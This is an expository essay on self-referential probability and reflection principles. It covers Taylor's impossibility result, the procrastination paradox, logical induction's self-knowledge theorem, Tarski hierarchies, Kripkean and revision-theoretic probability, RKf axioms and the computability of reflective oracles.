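### The general principle gets probability 0

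To state the general claim in the language L′, let R be the sentence

For all sentences φ and all rational a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then the statement that a < P(φ) < b has probability 1.

Let R be the inner reflection principle, and let C be the sentence "P is coherent and gives every theorem of T probability 1". If P obeys the outer principle, C and R are both true of P.

The trouble comes from H, the sentence equivalent to "P(⌜H⌝) < 1". The outer principle forces P(H) to be 1, so "not H" has probability 0. Now assume C and R, and reason inside T:

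1. Suppose P(⌜H⌝) < 1. By R, with a = −1 and b = 1, the statement "−1 < P(⌜H⌝) < 1" has probability 1.
2. That statement implies H, so by C the sentence H has probability 1 as well. This contradicts the supposition.
3. So P(⌜H⌝) = 1, which means that H is false.

T therefore proves "if C and R, then not H". A coherent assignment can't give a sentence a higher probability than any sentence that it implies, so P(C and R) is at most P(not H), which is 0, even though "C and R" is a true statement about the system.

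The argument uses R only for the sentence H. Suppose the system is certain of C. It is also certain of H, and therefore that H has probability below 1. Since "−1 < P(⌜H⌝) < 1" is equivalent to H, the system is certain that this statement also has probability below 1. So H is a counterexample to R in almost every model one might draw, though the statement's probability falls short of 1 by only an infinitesimal amount.

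*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* meets the same obstacle in an axiomatic theory. Its minimal theory becomes inconsistent if we add the principle that whenever a sentence has probability below 1, it is certain that its probability is below 1. This principle is R with a = −1 and b = 1. For a closely related principle, the paper notes that such a result doesn't rule out its being true in some model of the theory. The contradiction arises because adding a principle as an axiom makes it provable, and anything provable gets probability 1.

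### Having one half without the other

Jessica Taylor published an impossibility result for the same inner principle in 2015. No coherent assignment that obeys the outer principle gives positive probability to its own coherence together with the inner principle. It was already known that such an assignment can't be certain of both, but Taylor had a reason to care about small probabilities. With Christiano and Fallenstein, she was trying to build a probabilistic logic that could reason about reflective oracles, and through them about itself. If the system gave its own reflection principle even a little probability, it could condition on the principle, replacing each P(φ) by

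P(φ and R) / P(R),

and so become certain of R. Repeating the step might have added more reflective strength each time. If the system is certain of its own coherence, though, P(R) is 0 and the fraction has no value.

Taylor also stated, without proof, that an assignment can have either half of what she wanted. It can obey the outer principle and be certain of its own coherence, or it can be certain of its own coherence and the inner principle but fail the outer one. Both claims have short proofs if T has a model whose natural numbers are the ordinary ones.

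To prove the first claim, we can repeat the existence proof using only assignments that give C probability 1. We need to check that f(P), the set of assignments that are right about P, still has a member. Take the model with ordinary numbers and interpret the symbol P as the assignment P. Since P is coherent, C is true in this model. So the assignment that gives probability 1 to every sentence true in the model gives probability 1 to C, and it is right about P as before. The rest of the proof still works.

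For the second, start with an assignment P that obeys the outer principle, and interpret the symbol as P in the same model. Both C and R are true there. Let Q give 1 to every sentence true in this model and 0 to every other sentence. Q is coherent, and it gives 1 to C and R. But H is false in the model, because P(H) = 1, so Q(H) = 0. Yet Q gives 1 to the statement that H has probability 1, so it fails the outer principle as badly as an assignment can. Q can still give 1 to the reflection principle because the symbol in it describes P, not Q.

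### Allowing a margin of error

R fails at H by only an infinitesimal amount, which suggests repairing it with a small margin of error. A reader of Taylor's post proposed choosing a small ε and requiring the system to assign probability 1 to the statement that if a < P(φ) < b, then it assigns probability 1 to a − ε < P(φ) < b + ε.

A reply showed that the outer principle already gives something close to this for each φ, a and b, if "certain of the wider statement" becomes "more than 1 − ε sure of the wider statement". If the system gives probability 0 to "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b", it is certain of the conditional, because the "if" part is false. Otherwise it gives that statement positive probability, and then P(φ) really does lie between a and b, endpoints included. So P(φ) lies strictly inside the wider interval, and the outer principle makes the system certain of the wider statement. Applied a second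 time, the principle makes it certain that the wider statement has probability above 1 − ε. (It would not make it certain that this probability is exactly 1, which is why the proposal needed changing.)

The system therefore assigns probability 1 to every instance and, by countable additivity, to all of them holding together. This does not guarantee that it assigns probability 1 to the single sentence "for all φ, a and b …". The drawn model is almost always nonstandard, so it contains extra numbers that count as codes of sentences within the model. The phrase "for all φ" covers these too, but the outer principle does not apply to them.

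The person who gave the proof believed that Christiano could show the general version to be impossible for small enough ε, but did not remember the details. Another comment sketched the suspected obstacle using Lipschitz functions. A function is Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their inputs. In finitely many dimensions, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every such function from a closed ball to itself has a fixed point. This fails in infinitely many dimensions if we measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, because some Lipschitz functions from the ball to itself then move every point by at least some fixed amount. If a family of liar sentences encoded such a function, every assignment would be wrong by more than ε somewhere. Its writer warned that the argument needed checking and might rule out only a slightly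 stronger principle. Letting ε depend on φ might also help, but nobody in the discussion had a good rule for choosing it.

A different repair changes what the general principle covers. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which a liar sentence can be neither true nor false. The principle that one knows one's own probabilities still leads to paradox there if it is stated naively. It becomes consistent when one uses a truth predicate to move between a sentence and its name, so that the principle applies if it is *true* that φ has a certain probability. The drawback is that some sentences, including the liar, may have no definite status, which the assignments P avoid.

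### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

The same pattern appears in Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it has enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Löb's theorem generalises this. Such a theory can prove that its proofs of A are reliable, in the form "if A is provable, then A", only if it can prove A itself. Gödel's theorem is the case in which A is a contradiction.

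*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that may act only once it has proved some sentence A. The machine might prove "A, or A is provable". We, who trust the machine's axioms, can conclude that A is true in either case, but the machine generally can't. Giving it a truth predicate for its original theory doesn't help, since the proof of A may use the new predicate. By Löb's theorem, no consistent extension of the theory lets the machine infer A in general from "A is provable in that extension".

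*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* shows that using probability loosens this restriction only slightly, even though a sentence with probability 1 need not be true. Its theory has a rule that gives probability 1 to each sentence one proves. Suppose a consistent extension S could also prove the general statement "every sentence provable in S has probability 1". Let φ be equivalent to "φ is provable in S but does not have probability 1". The general statement refutes φ, so by the rule "not φ" has probability 1 and φ has probability 0. The general statement then implies that φ is not provable in S. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so by proving that φ is unprovable, S proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is then inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption.

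The analogy with P has limits. P does better than a formal theory on consistency, since a system that obeys the outer principle can be certain of its own coherence, and so of the consistency of T. Gödel's theorem does not forbid this, because no program can list the sentences to which P gives probability 1. If one could, we could compute P(φ) by waiting for statements that place it in narrower and narrower intervals, but P is not computable. P does worse on calibration, because it rejects the conjunction of C and R, whereas a theory that has only true theorems leaves its own consistency undecided.

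### The procrastination paradox

The group at the 2013 workshop wanted agents that could trust their successors, but this trust can go wrong when the line of successors is endless. Suppose each agent can press a button or leave it to the next, and all that matters is that one of them eventually presses it. An agent that trusts its successor's reasoning may conclude that the next agent will either press the button or have good grounds to believe that a later one will, so there is no need to press it now. If every agent reasons this way, nobody presses the button.

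*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem about ordinary theories by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends the usual axioms of arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then they all have only nonstandard models. Each agent's belief that someone will press the button can be consistent, but it is not true of the ordinary numbers.

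The probability predicate fails in the same way, and the outer principle is enough to show it. Suppose agent n presses the button unless P assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to a press by some later agent. The diagonal lemma lets us write this rule as a formula that refers to itself. Let cₙ be the probability that P assigns to a press after agent n. Suppose cₙ is below 0.99. Any press after agent n + 1 is also a press after agent n, so cₙ₊₁ is below 0.99 too. The outer principle makes the system certain of this, so it is certain that agent n + 1 presses. But then cₙ is 1, which is a contradiction. So every cₙ is at least 0.99, and no agent presses.

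If the values cₙ are above 0.99, the system assigns probability 1 to each individual agent not pressing, but probability at least 0.99 to some agent pressing. In the models that make this possible, the agent who presses has a number larger than every ordinary number.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* constructs the version for oracles. Let Bᵢ be a machine that is meant to output 1 if agent i or a later agent presses. Agent i presses unless the oracle answers 1 about the next such machine:

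Aᵢ() = 1 − O(Bᵢ₊₁, 1).

Bᵢ would never finish if it ran all the later agents, so it uses the binary search on the program "output 1 if Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁ does", which gives it that program's output distribution without running it. Suppose some Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability below 1. Then so does Bᵢ₊₁, and the rule for answer 0 makes agent i press. But that makes Bᵢ output 1 with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption. So every Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability 1, every query (Bᵢ₊₁, 1) is a tie, and the oracle may answer 1 each time. If it does, no agent presses.

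The oracle's answers break no rule, since each machine Bᵢ does output 1. But when no agent presses the button, Bᵢ only copies Bᵢ₊₁, which copies Bᵢ₊₂, and so on. This is the truth-teller with an infinite chain in place of a loop. The machines' outputs agree with one another, but nothing makes them reflect whether the button was pressed.

Commenters there disagree about how much this matters. One notes that the agents' reasoning is an induction with no starting point. In a finite universe, or with any built-in countdown that must reach zero, the last agent has nobody to defer to and presses the button. Another finds it hard to take failures in infinite situations seriously, since so many ways of reasoning fail in them. The reply is that a person sees at once that waiting forever is a mistake, so a formal theory of reasoning that misses this has not captured how people reason about infinite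 cases, which is a reason to be less confident in what it implies about AI.

Fallenstein suggested making late actions matter less. Suppose a press now is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. Waiting is then worth at most 0.9, whatever the oracle outputs about the future, so each agent presses immediately. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the button stands for. A commenter asks whether a flourishing civilization that eventually dies could, if it lasts long enough, be almost as good as one that continues indefinitely, and anyone who answers no can't discount late actions this way.

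### What an oracle's answers can certify

Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective oracle from outside, by comparing its answers with the true output probabilities of machines. The machines themselves receive only zeros and ones, which aren't always enough to determine whether a query was a tie. Two different answers to the same query show that it was a tie, but only to someone who already knows that the oracle is reflective.

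A machine V can check the oracle for mistakes. It goes through all queries (M, p) over and over, asking the oracle and also running M many times, with longer and longer time limits, to estimate how often M outputs 0 or 1. V outputs 0 and stops if the oracle answers 0 although M's frequency of output 1 is clearly above p, or answers 1 although M's frequency of output 0 is clearly above 1 − p. If the oracle breaks a rule anywhere, V eventually stops with probability 1. If the oracle is reflective and the samples are large enough, V runs forever with probability above 99 percent.

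Suppose we ask the oracle about (V, 1/2). If the oracle is reflective, V never outputs 1 and outputs 0 with probability below 1/100, so neither rule applies and either answer is allowed. If the oracle isn't reflective, the correct answer is 0, but we have no reason to trust the oracle to give it. An answer of 1 is therefore no evidence that the oracle is reflective. Unlike P, a reflective oracle doesn't have to reject its own reflectivity, but its answer to the question is uninformative.

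### Logical induction

Neither P nor a reflective oracle can be run on a computer. Even without self-reference, no program can compute a coherent assignment, and *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out that the consistent outcomes together have probability zero in any computable distribution.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, who introduced logical induction in 2016, accept this and ask for coherence only in the limit. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences each day, while a slow deductive process lists theorems. Its probabilities can be thought of as prices: a share in a sentence φ pays 1 if φ is true, and anyone may buy or sell it at the day's price. Roughly, the prices must not allow unlimited profits to any trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount. If the prices repeatedly failed to reflect some pattern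 that a fast program can recognise, a trader could exploit the error forever.

The inductor is a program, so its prices are facts of arithmetic, and it can have opinions about them. *Self-knowledge*, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls the relevant theorem, resembles the outer principle with two margins added. Take a sequence of sentences φₙ and bounds aₙ and bₙ that one can compute efficiently, and choose any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0. Then there are further margins εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

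- if the price of φₙ lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the inductor gives "the price of φₙ today is between aₙ and bₙ" a probability above 1 − εₙ;
- if the price lies outside the wider interval from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, it gives that statement a probability below εₙ.

With δₙ = 1/n, for example, the theorem applies on day 1000 to a price of 0.35 and the interval from 0.3 to 0.4, but not to a price of 0.3995. By day 10,000 it covers that price too, but it never covers a price exactly on the boundary. The theorem guarantees that εₙ shrinks, but not how quickly, so the inductor may still be badly wrong about itself on a particular day.

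The liar becomes a sequence of sentences, one for each day, where χₙ is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.5. If the price were below 0.49 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy each time and collect 1 on every share, because each of those sentences would be true. If it were above 0.51 infinitely often, a trader could sell at a profit. The inductor must not allow unlimited profits, so the prices converge to 0.5. A trader can't exploit the differences that remain, because the rules require the size of a trade to depend continuously on the price. Someone who buys below 0.5 and sells above it must therefore make smaller trades as the price approaches 0.5.

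*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* compares these sentences to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a prisoner is to hang on a day when he does not expect it. It also offers a version for people, the claim that at precisely 10 tomorrow morning you will give this very claim a probability of less than 80 percent. Being confident at that moment that the claim is true would make it false, and vice versa, so the sensible course is to stay so close to 80 percent that you can't tell which side you will be on.

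Unlike the sentence G, whose probability stays at 1/2 permanently, χₙ is eventually settled. Its price on day n is a definite rational number, so χₙ is either true or false. The deductive process eventually lists χₙ or its negation, and from then on the price of χₙ moves towards 1 or 0. On day n, the inductor is unsure about that day's price because it has not yet had time to work it out.

Logical inductors also trust their later beliefs, in a sense that must be stated with the same care. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that your probability for φ, given that your probability for φ at a later time will be a, should be a. He considered this uncontroversial when the two times are the same. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* uses the sentence H to prove that this same-time case contradicts its minimal axioms. Given that H has probability 1, H is false, so its probability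 under that condition should be 0.

In the inductor's version, roughly, its current probability for φ, given that its later probability for φ will be above p, is at least about p. This condition counts only partly when the later probability is barely above p. A sharp cutoff would bring back the liar paradox, because a sentence that is true exactly when its later probability is below 0.5 is certainly false if that probability is 0.5 or more. The inductor expects that probability to be so close to 0.5 that, with the gradual cutoff, the condition hardly counts.

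A logical inductor may assign some probability to its own general reliability. The proof that it has self-knowledge assumes that its axioms are consistent, and the rest of the proof seems to need only what arithmetic can express. If so, the axioms prove "if these axioms are consistent, this algorithm has self-knowledge". By Gödel's theorem, the axioms don't prove their own consistency, but as long as they don't refute it, the inductor assigns their consistency positive probability in the limit. It therefore assigns at least that much probability to its own self-knowledge. By contrast, P assigns probability 0 to the conjunction of its exact reflection principle and its own coherence.

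## Hierarchies of truth predicates and staged theories of probability

The conjunction of C and R is true of an assignment P that obeys the outer reflection principle, but P gives it probability 0, so we can assert it only from outside the system. Tarski's hierarchy likewise expresses truth for each language from outside that language, using a separate predicate one level up.

### Building the hierarchy

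The lowest language, L₀, is the language of arithmetic. The clauses for its truth predicate, T₀, follow the way sentences are built:

- an equation is true if its two sides have the same value;
- "not φ" is true if φ is not;
- "φ or ψ" is true if at least one of them is;
- "for all x, φ(x)" is true if φ(n) is true for every number n.

These clauses yield schema T for each sentence of L₀. They also let us prove, by induction on the length of proofs, that every theorem of arithmetic is true, and hence that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove about itself. Adding T₀ to L₀ gives L₁. The truth predicate for L₁, T₁, obeys the same clauses and one more, that "T₀(⌜φ⌝)" is true if φ is a sentence of L₀ and T₀ holds of φ. Adding T₁ to L₁ gives L₂, and so on.

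We can claim that "0 = 0" is true, that it is true that it is true, and so on without end. Each finite part of this claim belongs to some Lₙ, but no Lₙ contains all of it. We therefore combine all the finite levels in a language L_ω, where ω is the first transfinite ordinal, the one after all the finite ones, and add a truth predicate T_ω for this language. The next languages are L_ω₊₁, L_ω₊₂ and so on, followed by another language that combines them all.

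Each truth predicate covers the sentences of every lower level, but not those of its own level. The same holds for probability predicates P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, where Pₙ covers the sentences of Lₙ. The sentence G, "the probability of this sentence is less than 1/2", then needs an index on the word "probability". If the index is 0, G contains P₀ and belongs to L₁, so P₀ assigns it no probability. If we read G as "P₀ assigns this sentence a probability below 1/2", it is false, and P₁ can assign it probability 0 without contradiction.

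### How far up one may trust

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes a machine that may act only once it has proved a sentence. This machine is a practical test of the hierarchy. With T₀, it can rely on proofs in arithmetic but not on proofs that use T₀ itself. Adding T₁ lets it rely on proofs that use T₀, but not on proofs that use T₁. If the machine has all the finite levels, it can justify its trust in any particular one, but the claim that all of them are sound requires level ω. However many levels are added, the machine cannot prove the soundness of the level at which it reasons.

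A reasoner who uses transfinite levels must also trust that no series of levels descends forever. Otherwise the truth of a sentence could depend on lower and lower levels without ever reaching arithmetic. By Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong's theorem about the procrastination paradox, theories arranged in such a descent have only nonstandard models. Gerhard Gentzen showed that ordinary arithmetic can justify induction along each ordinal below the ordinal ε₀, but not along ε₀ itself, so a reasoner needs stronger assumptions to go higher.

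### One concept or many

The usual complaint about the hierarchy is that it replaces one concept of truth with infinitely many, and this applies to probability too. As *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* points out, we speak of chance, not of chance₀, chance₁ and so on. A hierarchy also has trouble expressing "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", where "non-extremal" means strictly between 0 and 1. This sentence covers all of Billy's beliefs, including any about probabilities, but each indexed version covers only the beliefs below some level.

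Speakers may not know which index they need. In another example from the same paper, a candidate named Smith says during an election campaign that he does not assign high probability to any statement the eventual winner makes that day. If Smith wins, the remark applies to itself and behaves much like G. Whether it refers to itself depends on the election result, so no rule of grammar could have excluded it beforehand.

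Glanzberg (2003), in *Truth, Reflection, and Hierarchies*, replies that mathematical proof splits into a hierarchy in the same way, and that nobody considers this a problem. Given any precise account of proof, we can reflect on whether it is correct, and doing so gives us a stronger account. For example, someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic has reason to accept that they are consistent, although the axioms don't prove it.

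Glanzberg's argument that truth works like this starts from the view that "true" does not apply to the liar. He represents this view by a consistent theory, TP, whose four rules of inference lead from φ to "φ is true" and back, and from "not φ" to "φ is not true" and back. TP proves neither that the liar is true nor that it isn't. But no consistent extension of TP can prove that the liar is true, so we seem entitled to conclude that it is not true, which is the liar sentence itself. Logicians call this argument the Strengthened Liar.

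An opponent of hierarchies can answer that TP is the whole theory of truth, so we should conclude only what TP proves. This answer relies on the principle that if TP proves "φ is true", then φ is true. By the opponent's own standard, TP should prove that principle too. But if it did, by Löb's theorem it would prove that the liar sentence is true, and from that a contradiction. Glanzberg calls this the Fortified Liar and concludes that the principle has to be stated one level up in the hierarchy.

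The argument depends on holding opponents to that standard. One could accept that TP is correct without requiring TP to prove it. Glanzberg reports that one opponent, Reinhardt, did roughly this when he stated the principle but disavowed its provability. Anyone who uses the predicate P is in a similar position regarding C and R.

Glanzberg (2012), in *Complexity and Hierarchy in Truth Predicates*, connects the defence with the view that a sentence's truth depends on what its words refer to and how they combine. On this view, speakers grasp this dependence implicitly, but spelling it out is hard, and a single attempt may not capture all of it. Reflecting on the attempt then leads to a further level. Deflationists, who hold that there is little more to truth than the interchangeability of φ and "φ is true", can't use this defence, as Glanzberg acknowledges. In this paper he argues only that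 ending up with a hierarchy is not a bad result, not that it is unavoidable. His defence gives a reason for having levels, but it doesn't supply a single predicate for the sentence about Annie and Billy.

### Kripkean probability: levels as stages of evaluation

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* keeps a single language and moves the levels into the procedure that evaluates sentences. Its author, Catrin Campbell-Moore, adapts Kripke's theory of truth to a collection of possible worlds. Each world w comes with a probability distribution over the worlds, which represents what an agent in w believes. At the start, no sentence has a verdict anywhere. Sentences without truth or probability then get their verdicts from the facts of each world, and later stages apply two rules:

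- "φ has probability at least α" becomes true at w if the worlds where φ is already true have total probability at least α;
- it becomes false at w if the worlds where φ is already false have total probability above 1 − α.

Suppose an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a blue ball and tells the agent only that it isn't yellow, so the agent gives blue and red probability 1/2 each. The staged procedure first assigns a truth value to "the ball is blue", then to "the probability of blue is 1/2", and then to "it is certain that the probability of blue is 1/2". These sentences would occupy successive levels of a hierarchy, but here they belong to one language and differ only in the stage at which they receive a truth value. Since later stages never change a truth value already assigned, the procedure eventually reaches a fixed point, where a further stage adds nothing.

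G is never decided at any world. The rules make G true at a world only if G is already false at worlds with total probability above 1/2, and false only if G is already true at worlds with total probability at least 1/2, so neither can happen first. The agent's probability for G is therefore only a range, from 0 to 1. The sentence "the ball is blue or G" is true at the blue world and undecided at the red one, so its probability ranges from 1/2 to 1.

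If the agent is certain of its own probabilities, we cannot settle G by guessing its verdicts at the start and looking for a fixed point that confirms them. All the worlds the agent considers possible then contain the same distribution, so G has the same verdict at all of them. G's probability would be 1 if it were true at these worlds and 0 if it were false, and in either case the rules would give the opposite verdict.

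The last step returns to ordinary logic by counting undecided statements about truth and probability as false. The statement that G's probability is less than 1/2 is then false, so G is false. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, uses a sentence stating that its own probability is *not greater* than 1/2. That sentence is true, because it negates an undecided statement, which now counts as false. The predicate P assigns probability 1/2 to both sentences.

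The final step also shows why the introspection principle must mention truth. In the final model, G's probability is not at least 1/2, because G has no definite probability. But the agent isn't certain of this, because the statement was undecided at every world. So the principle "if the probability of φ is not at least α, the agent is certain that it is not" fails for G. Campbell-Moore's version begins "if it is *true* that the probability of φ is not at least α". Undecided statements are not true, so this version doesn't apply to G, and it holds for every agent that is certain of its own probabilities.

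The drawback is that sentences such as G have no single probability. The ranges also break familiar laws. "G or not G" has a lower bound of 0 and "G and not G" has an upper bound of 1, while P gives these sentences probabilities 1 and 0 respectively. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* objects to undefined verdicts in general because they spread from paradoxes to many sentences of interest, such as "Every sentence is either true or not true", which has an instance about the liar. However, any sentence whose evaluation ends in facts about something other than truth and probability does get an exact probability.

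### Revision sequences and Convention T

The revision theory of truth also works in stages, but a later stage can reverse an earlier verdict. We begin with any set of sentences as a guess about which sentences are true, and at each stage we replace the set with the sentences that hold if "true" means "in the current set". "0 = 0 is true" settles after at most one revision, while the liar sentence alternates between holding and failing at successive stages.

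The revision theory classes every sentence that never settles as paradoxical, even if it fails only rarely. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, distinguish such sentences by how often they hold. The liar holds at half of the stages, so its probability is 1/2. A sentence that repeats the pattern true, true, false has probability 2/3. These numbers are frequencies along the sequence, not degrees of belief, and the theory gives each truth of arithmetic probability 1. The idea comes from earlier work by Hannes Leitgeb, who counted only the finite stages and proposed the Probabilistic Convention T as a replacement for schema T:

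Pr(φ) = Pr(T(⌜φ⌝)).

Under the convention, the probability of a sentence equals the probability that it is true. For the liar λ, which is equivalent to "λ is not true", this gives Pr(λ) = 1 − Pr(λ), so Pr(λ) = 1/2. The frequencies satisfy the convention because, at each stage, "φ is true" has the verdict that φ had one stage earlier. Over n stages, this delay changes the frequency by at most 1/n.

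Convention T is much weaker than schema T, because it compares only averages. The liar and the statement that it is true both have probability 1/2, but they have opposite truth values at every stage, so the equivalence λ ↔ T(⌜λ⌝) has probability 0.

Frequencies don't always converge. Campbell-Moore and colleagues describe a sentence whose verdict changes only at stages 3, 9, 27 and so on. Each block of equal verdicts is twice as long as everything before it, so the frequency keeps rising to at least 2/3 and falling to at most 1/3. To give every sentence a probability, they take finite samples of stages and choose which collections of samples count as "enough". The choice has to follow certain rules. For instance, exactly one of any collection and its complement must count as enough. A sentence has probability r if, for every margin, the samples in which its frequency is within that margin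 of r count as enough. If the choice favours samples made up of long unbroken runs, Convention T holds. But the choice is not unique, and the probability of a sentence whose frequency doesn't converge, such as the one above, can depend on it.

The finite stages alone are also not enough. One example is the claim that "0 = 0" is true, that it is true that "0 = 0" is true, and so on. If the initial guess is the empty set, each stage adds only one more repetition of "true", so the claim fails at every finite stage and gets probability 0. It needs stage ω, just as it needed level ω of Tarski's hierarchy. At that stage, the usual rule keeps every sentence that has settled as true, and the whole claim holds from then on. Campbell-Moore and colleagues therefore also draw their samples from transfinite sequences, and can give the claim probability 1 by ignoring the early stages.

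This theory's language has no symbol for probability, so it can't express G, and the liar is the nearest substitute. Campbell-Moore (2019), in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, extends the method to concepts with numerical values. The usual rule for stage ω covers only verdicts that have settled, so it places no condition on a probability that approaches 1/2 without staying there. She proposes that stage ω should also keep every closed property that the earlier stages have settled into, where a property is closed if it carries over to limits. "At least 1/4" is closed, but "less than 1" isn't, because numbers below 1 can approach 1. The existence proofs for P and for reflective oracles also need conditions that carry over to limits.

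What such a theory concludes about G depends on how it revises. Suppose we start from probability 0 and replace it at each stage by G's current truth value. We get 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and at stage ω Campbell-Moore's proposal allows only 0 or 1. Suppose we instead replace the probability by the fraction of earlier stages at which G held. Starting again from 0, we get

0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, …

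G holds whenever the number is below 1/2, which raises the number, and fails otherwise, which lowers it. The sequence converges to 1/2, and the proposal requires the number to be exactly 1/2 at stage ω.

### Axioms without levels

In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) give axioms for a probability predicate, Pr, that applies to every sentence of its own language. They use no levels or stages, and ask what else can be added to these axioms. The basic system, RKf, has the usual rules for "or" and "not", gives every true equation probability 1, and has a rule that gives probability 1 to any sentence proved in the system.

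For truth, that last rule, called Necessitation, contradicts Factivity, the principle that whatever is true is so. Theories of truth without levels have to give up one of them. Cieśliński and colleagues keep Necessitation and give up Factivity, which is easier for probability than for truth, because a sentence can have probability 1 and still be false. As we saw, adding certain principles of self-knowledge to RKf as axioms makes it inconsistent, but one can safely add the principle that if it is certain that φ has probability 1, then φ does have probability 1.

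RKf doesn't determine the probability of G. We can see this from a model that Cieśliński and colleagues build by revision. They run through the finite stages, collect the sentences that settle as true, and extend this collection to a consistent set that decides every sentence. Assigning probability 1 to the sentences in the set and 0 to all others satisfies the axioms. Since G alternates without settling, one such set contains G and another contains its negation. Weighted averages of the two resulting probability assignments also satisfy the axioms, and they can give G any rational probability from 0 to 1. G is true if its probability is 0.2 and false if its probability is 0.8, but RKf has no rule that makes the probability depend on whether G is true.

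The language of RKf has no levels, but levels appear in the analysis of its proofs. Each proof uses Necessitation only finitely many times, and Cieśliński and colleagues translate it into a finite hierarchy of truth predicates with enough levels for those uses. This hierarchy omits the clause for the universal quantifier and proves nothing new about numbers, so RKf proves nothing new about them either.

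A second system, RKσ, adds an axiom called the Gaifman condition. It requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, …, n has it. RKσ is consistent but ω-inconsistent, meaning that for some property, it proves for each individual number that the number has the property, but also proves that some number lacks it. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend RKf.

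The predicate P violates the Gaifman condition because it assigns probability 1 to the claim that some n satisfies P(⌜H⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/n, but probability 0 to the inequality for each particular n. Campbell-Moore's Kripkean semantics can satisfy a version of the condition for the lower and upper ends of its ranges, because it never has to assign an exact value to a sentence such as H.

### The verdicts on G

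| Theory | Where the levels are | Probability of G | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarski's hierarchy, with predicates Pₙ | In the language | G can't refer to its own level; the version with P₀ has probability 0 at the next level | One predicate for all sentences |
| Kripkean semantics | In the construction of the answer | Undetermined, from 0 to 1 | An exact probability for every sentence |
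| Revision theory of truth with frequencies | In the construction of the answer | Not expressible; the liar has 1/2 | Schema T, except as an equality of averages |
| RKf | Absent | Any rational number from 0 to 1 | Factivity, and most principles of self-knowledge as axioms |
| Probabilistic truth predicate P | Absent | Exactly 1/2 | Exact self-knowledge and the Gaifman condition |

RKf and P both apply one predicate to all sentences, and both give theorems probability 1. They differ on G because P satisfies the outer reflection principle, which rules out every value except 1/2. RKf allows both G and the equivalent sentence "G has probability below 1/2" to have probability 0.2. Adding the outer principle to RKf as an axiom would make the system inconsistent rather than fix the value at 1/2. P satisfies the principle but need not assign it probability 1.

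## Halting oracles and the computing power of a reflective oracle

Tarski's hierarchy has a counterpart for machines, the series of halting oracles that starts with the ordinary halting oracle and continues by Turing jumps. A reflective oracle is not in this series, but we can compare it with those oracles by asking what machines can compute with it and what is needed to compute it.

### The ladder of halting oracles

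Let A be an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. Its Turing jump, A′, answers whether any given machine halts when it uses A. A′ is at least as strong as A, because a machine with A′ can recover all of A's answers. To find out whether A answers 1 to question n, it constructs a second machine that asks A question n and halts exactly when the answer is 1, and then asks A′ whether that second machine halts.

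No machine with access to A can compute A′. Suppose some machine D with access to A could decide, for every M, whether M halts when it uses A. Let E be the machine that runs D on E's own code, then loops forever if D outputs "halts" and stops if D outputs "runs forever". D is wrong about E either way, so no such D exists, and A′ is strictly stronger than A.

The argument works for every A, so we can apply it to A′, then to the jump of A′, and so on. If 0 stands for an oracle that gives no help, then 0′ is the ordinary halting oracle, and

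0 < 0′ < 0″ < 0‴ < …

*Degrees of Unsolvability* (Simpson, 2009) explains that, by Post's theorem, this series essentially matches the classification of arithmetical formulas by their blocks of "for all" and "there exists". The nth oracle decides every sentence in Πₙ. For example, 0′ can decide whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because a search for a counterexample either halts or runs forever. Deciding whether there are infinitely many twin primes this way requires 0″, because the claim has the form "for every n there is a larger pair".

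An oracle that combines all the finite levels decides every sentence of arithmetic, so it has the same power as Tarski's predicate T₀. The first step of Tarski's hierarchy is therefore stronger than every finite level.

There are also oracles between the rungs, which are stronger than no oracle but weaker than 0′. Some reflective oracles are among them.

### A reflective oracle in the limit

A function f is limit computable if some program produces, for each input x, a sequence of guesses that converges to f(x). The halting problem is an example. We first guess "runs forever", then run the machine and change the guess if it halts. The guess changes at most once, but until it does, we can't tell whether it will.

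The limit computable functions are those that a machine can compute to any precision with 0′. Given the guesses, the machine uses 0′ to check whether any guess after the kth differs from the kth by more than, say, 1/100. This is a halting question, because a search for such a guess halts if there is one. The machine increases k until the answer is no. Conversely, we can run any machine that uses 0′ with our current guesses in place of the oracle's answers. A run that halts uses only finitely many answers, and the guesses for all of them eventually settle.

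The original proof that reflective oracles exist relies on Kakutani's theorem, which gives no procedure for finding the fixed point. Wyeth and colleagues recall that it seemed the completed probabilities might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy. But Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable.

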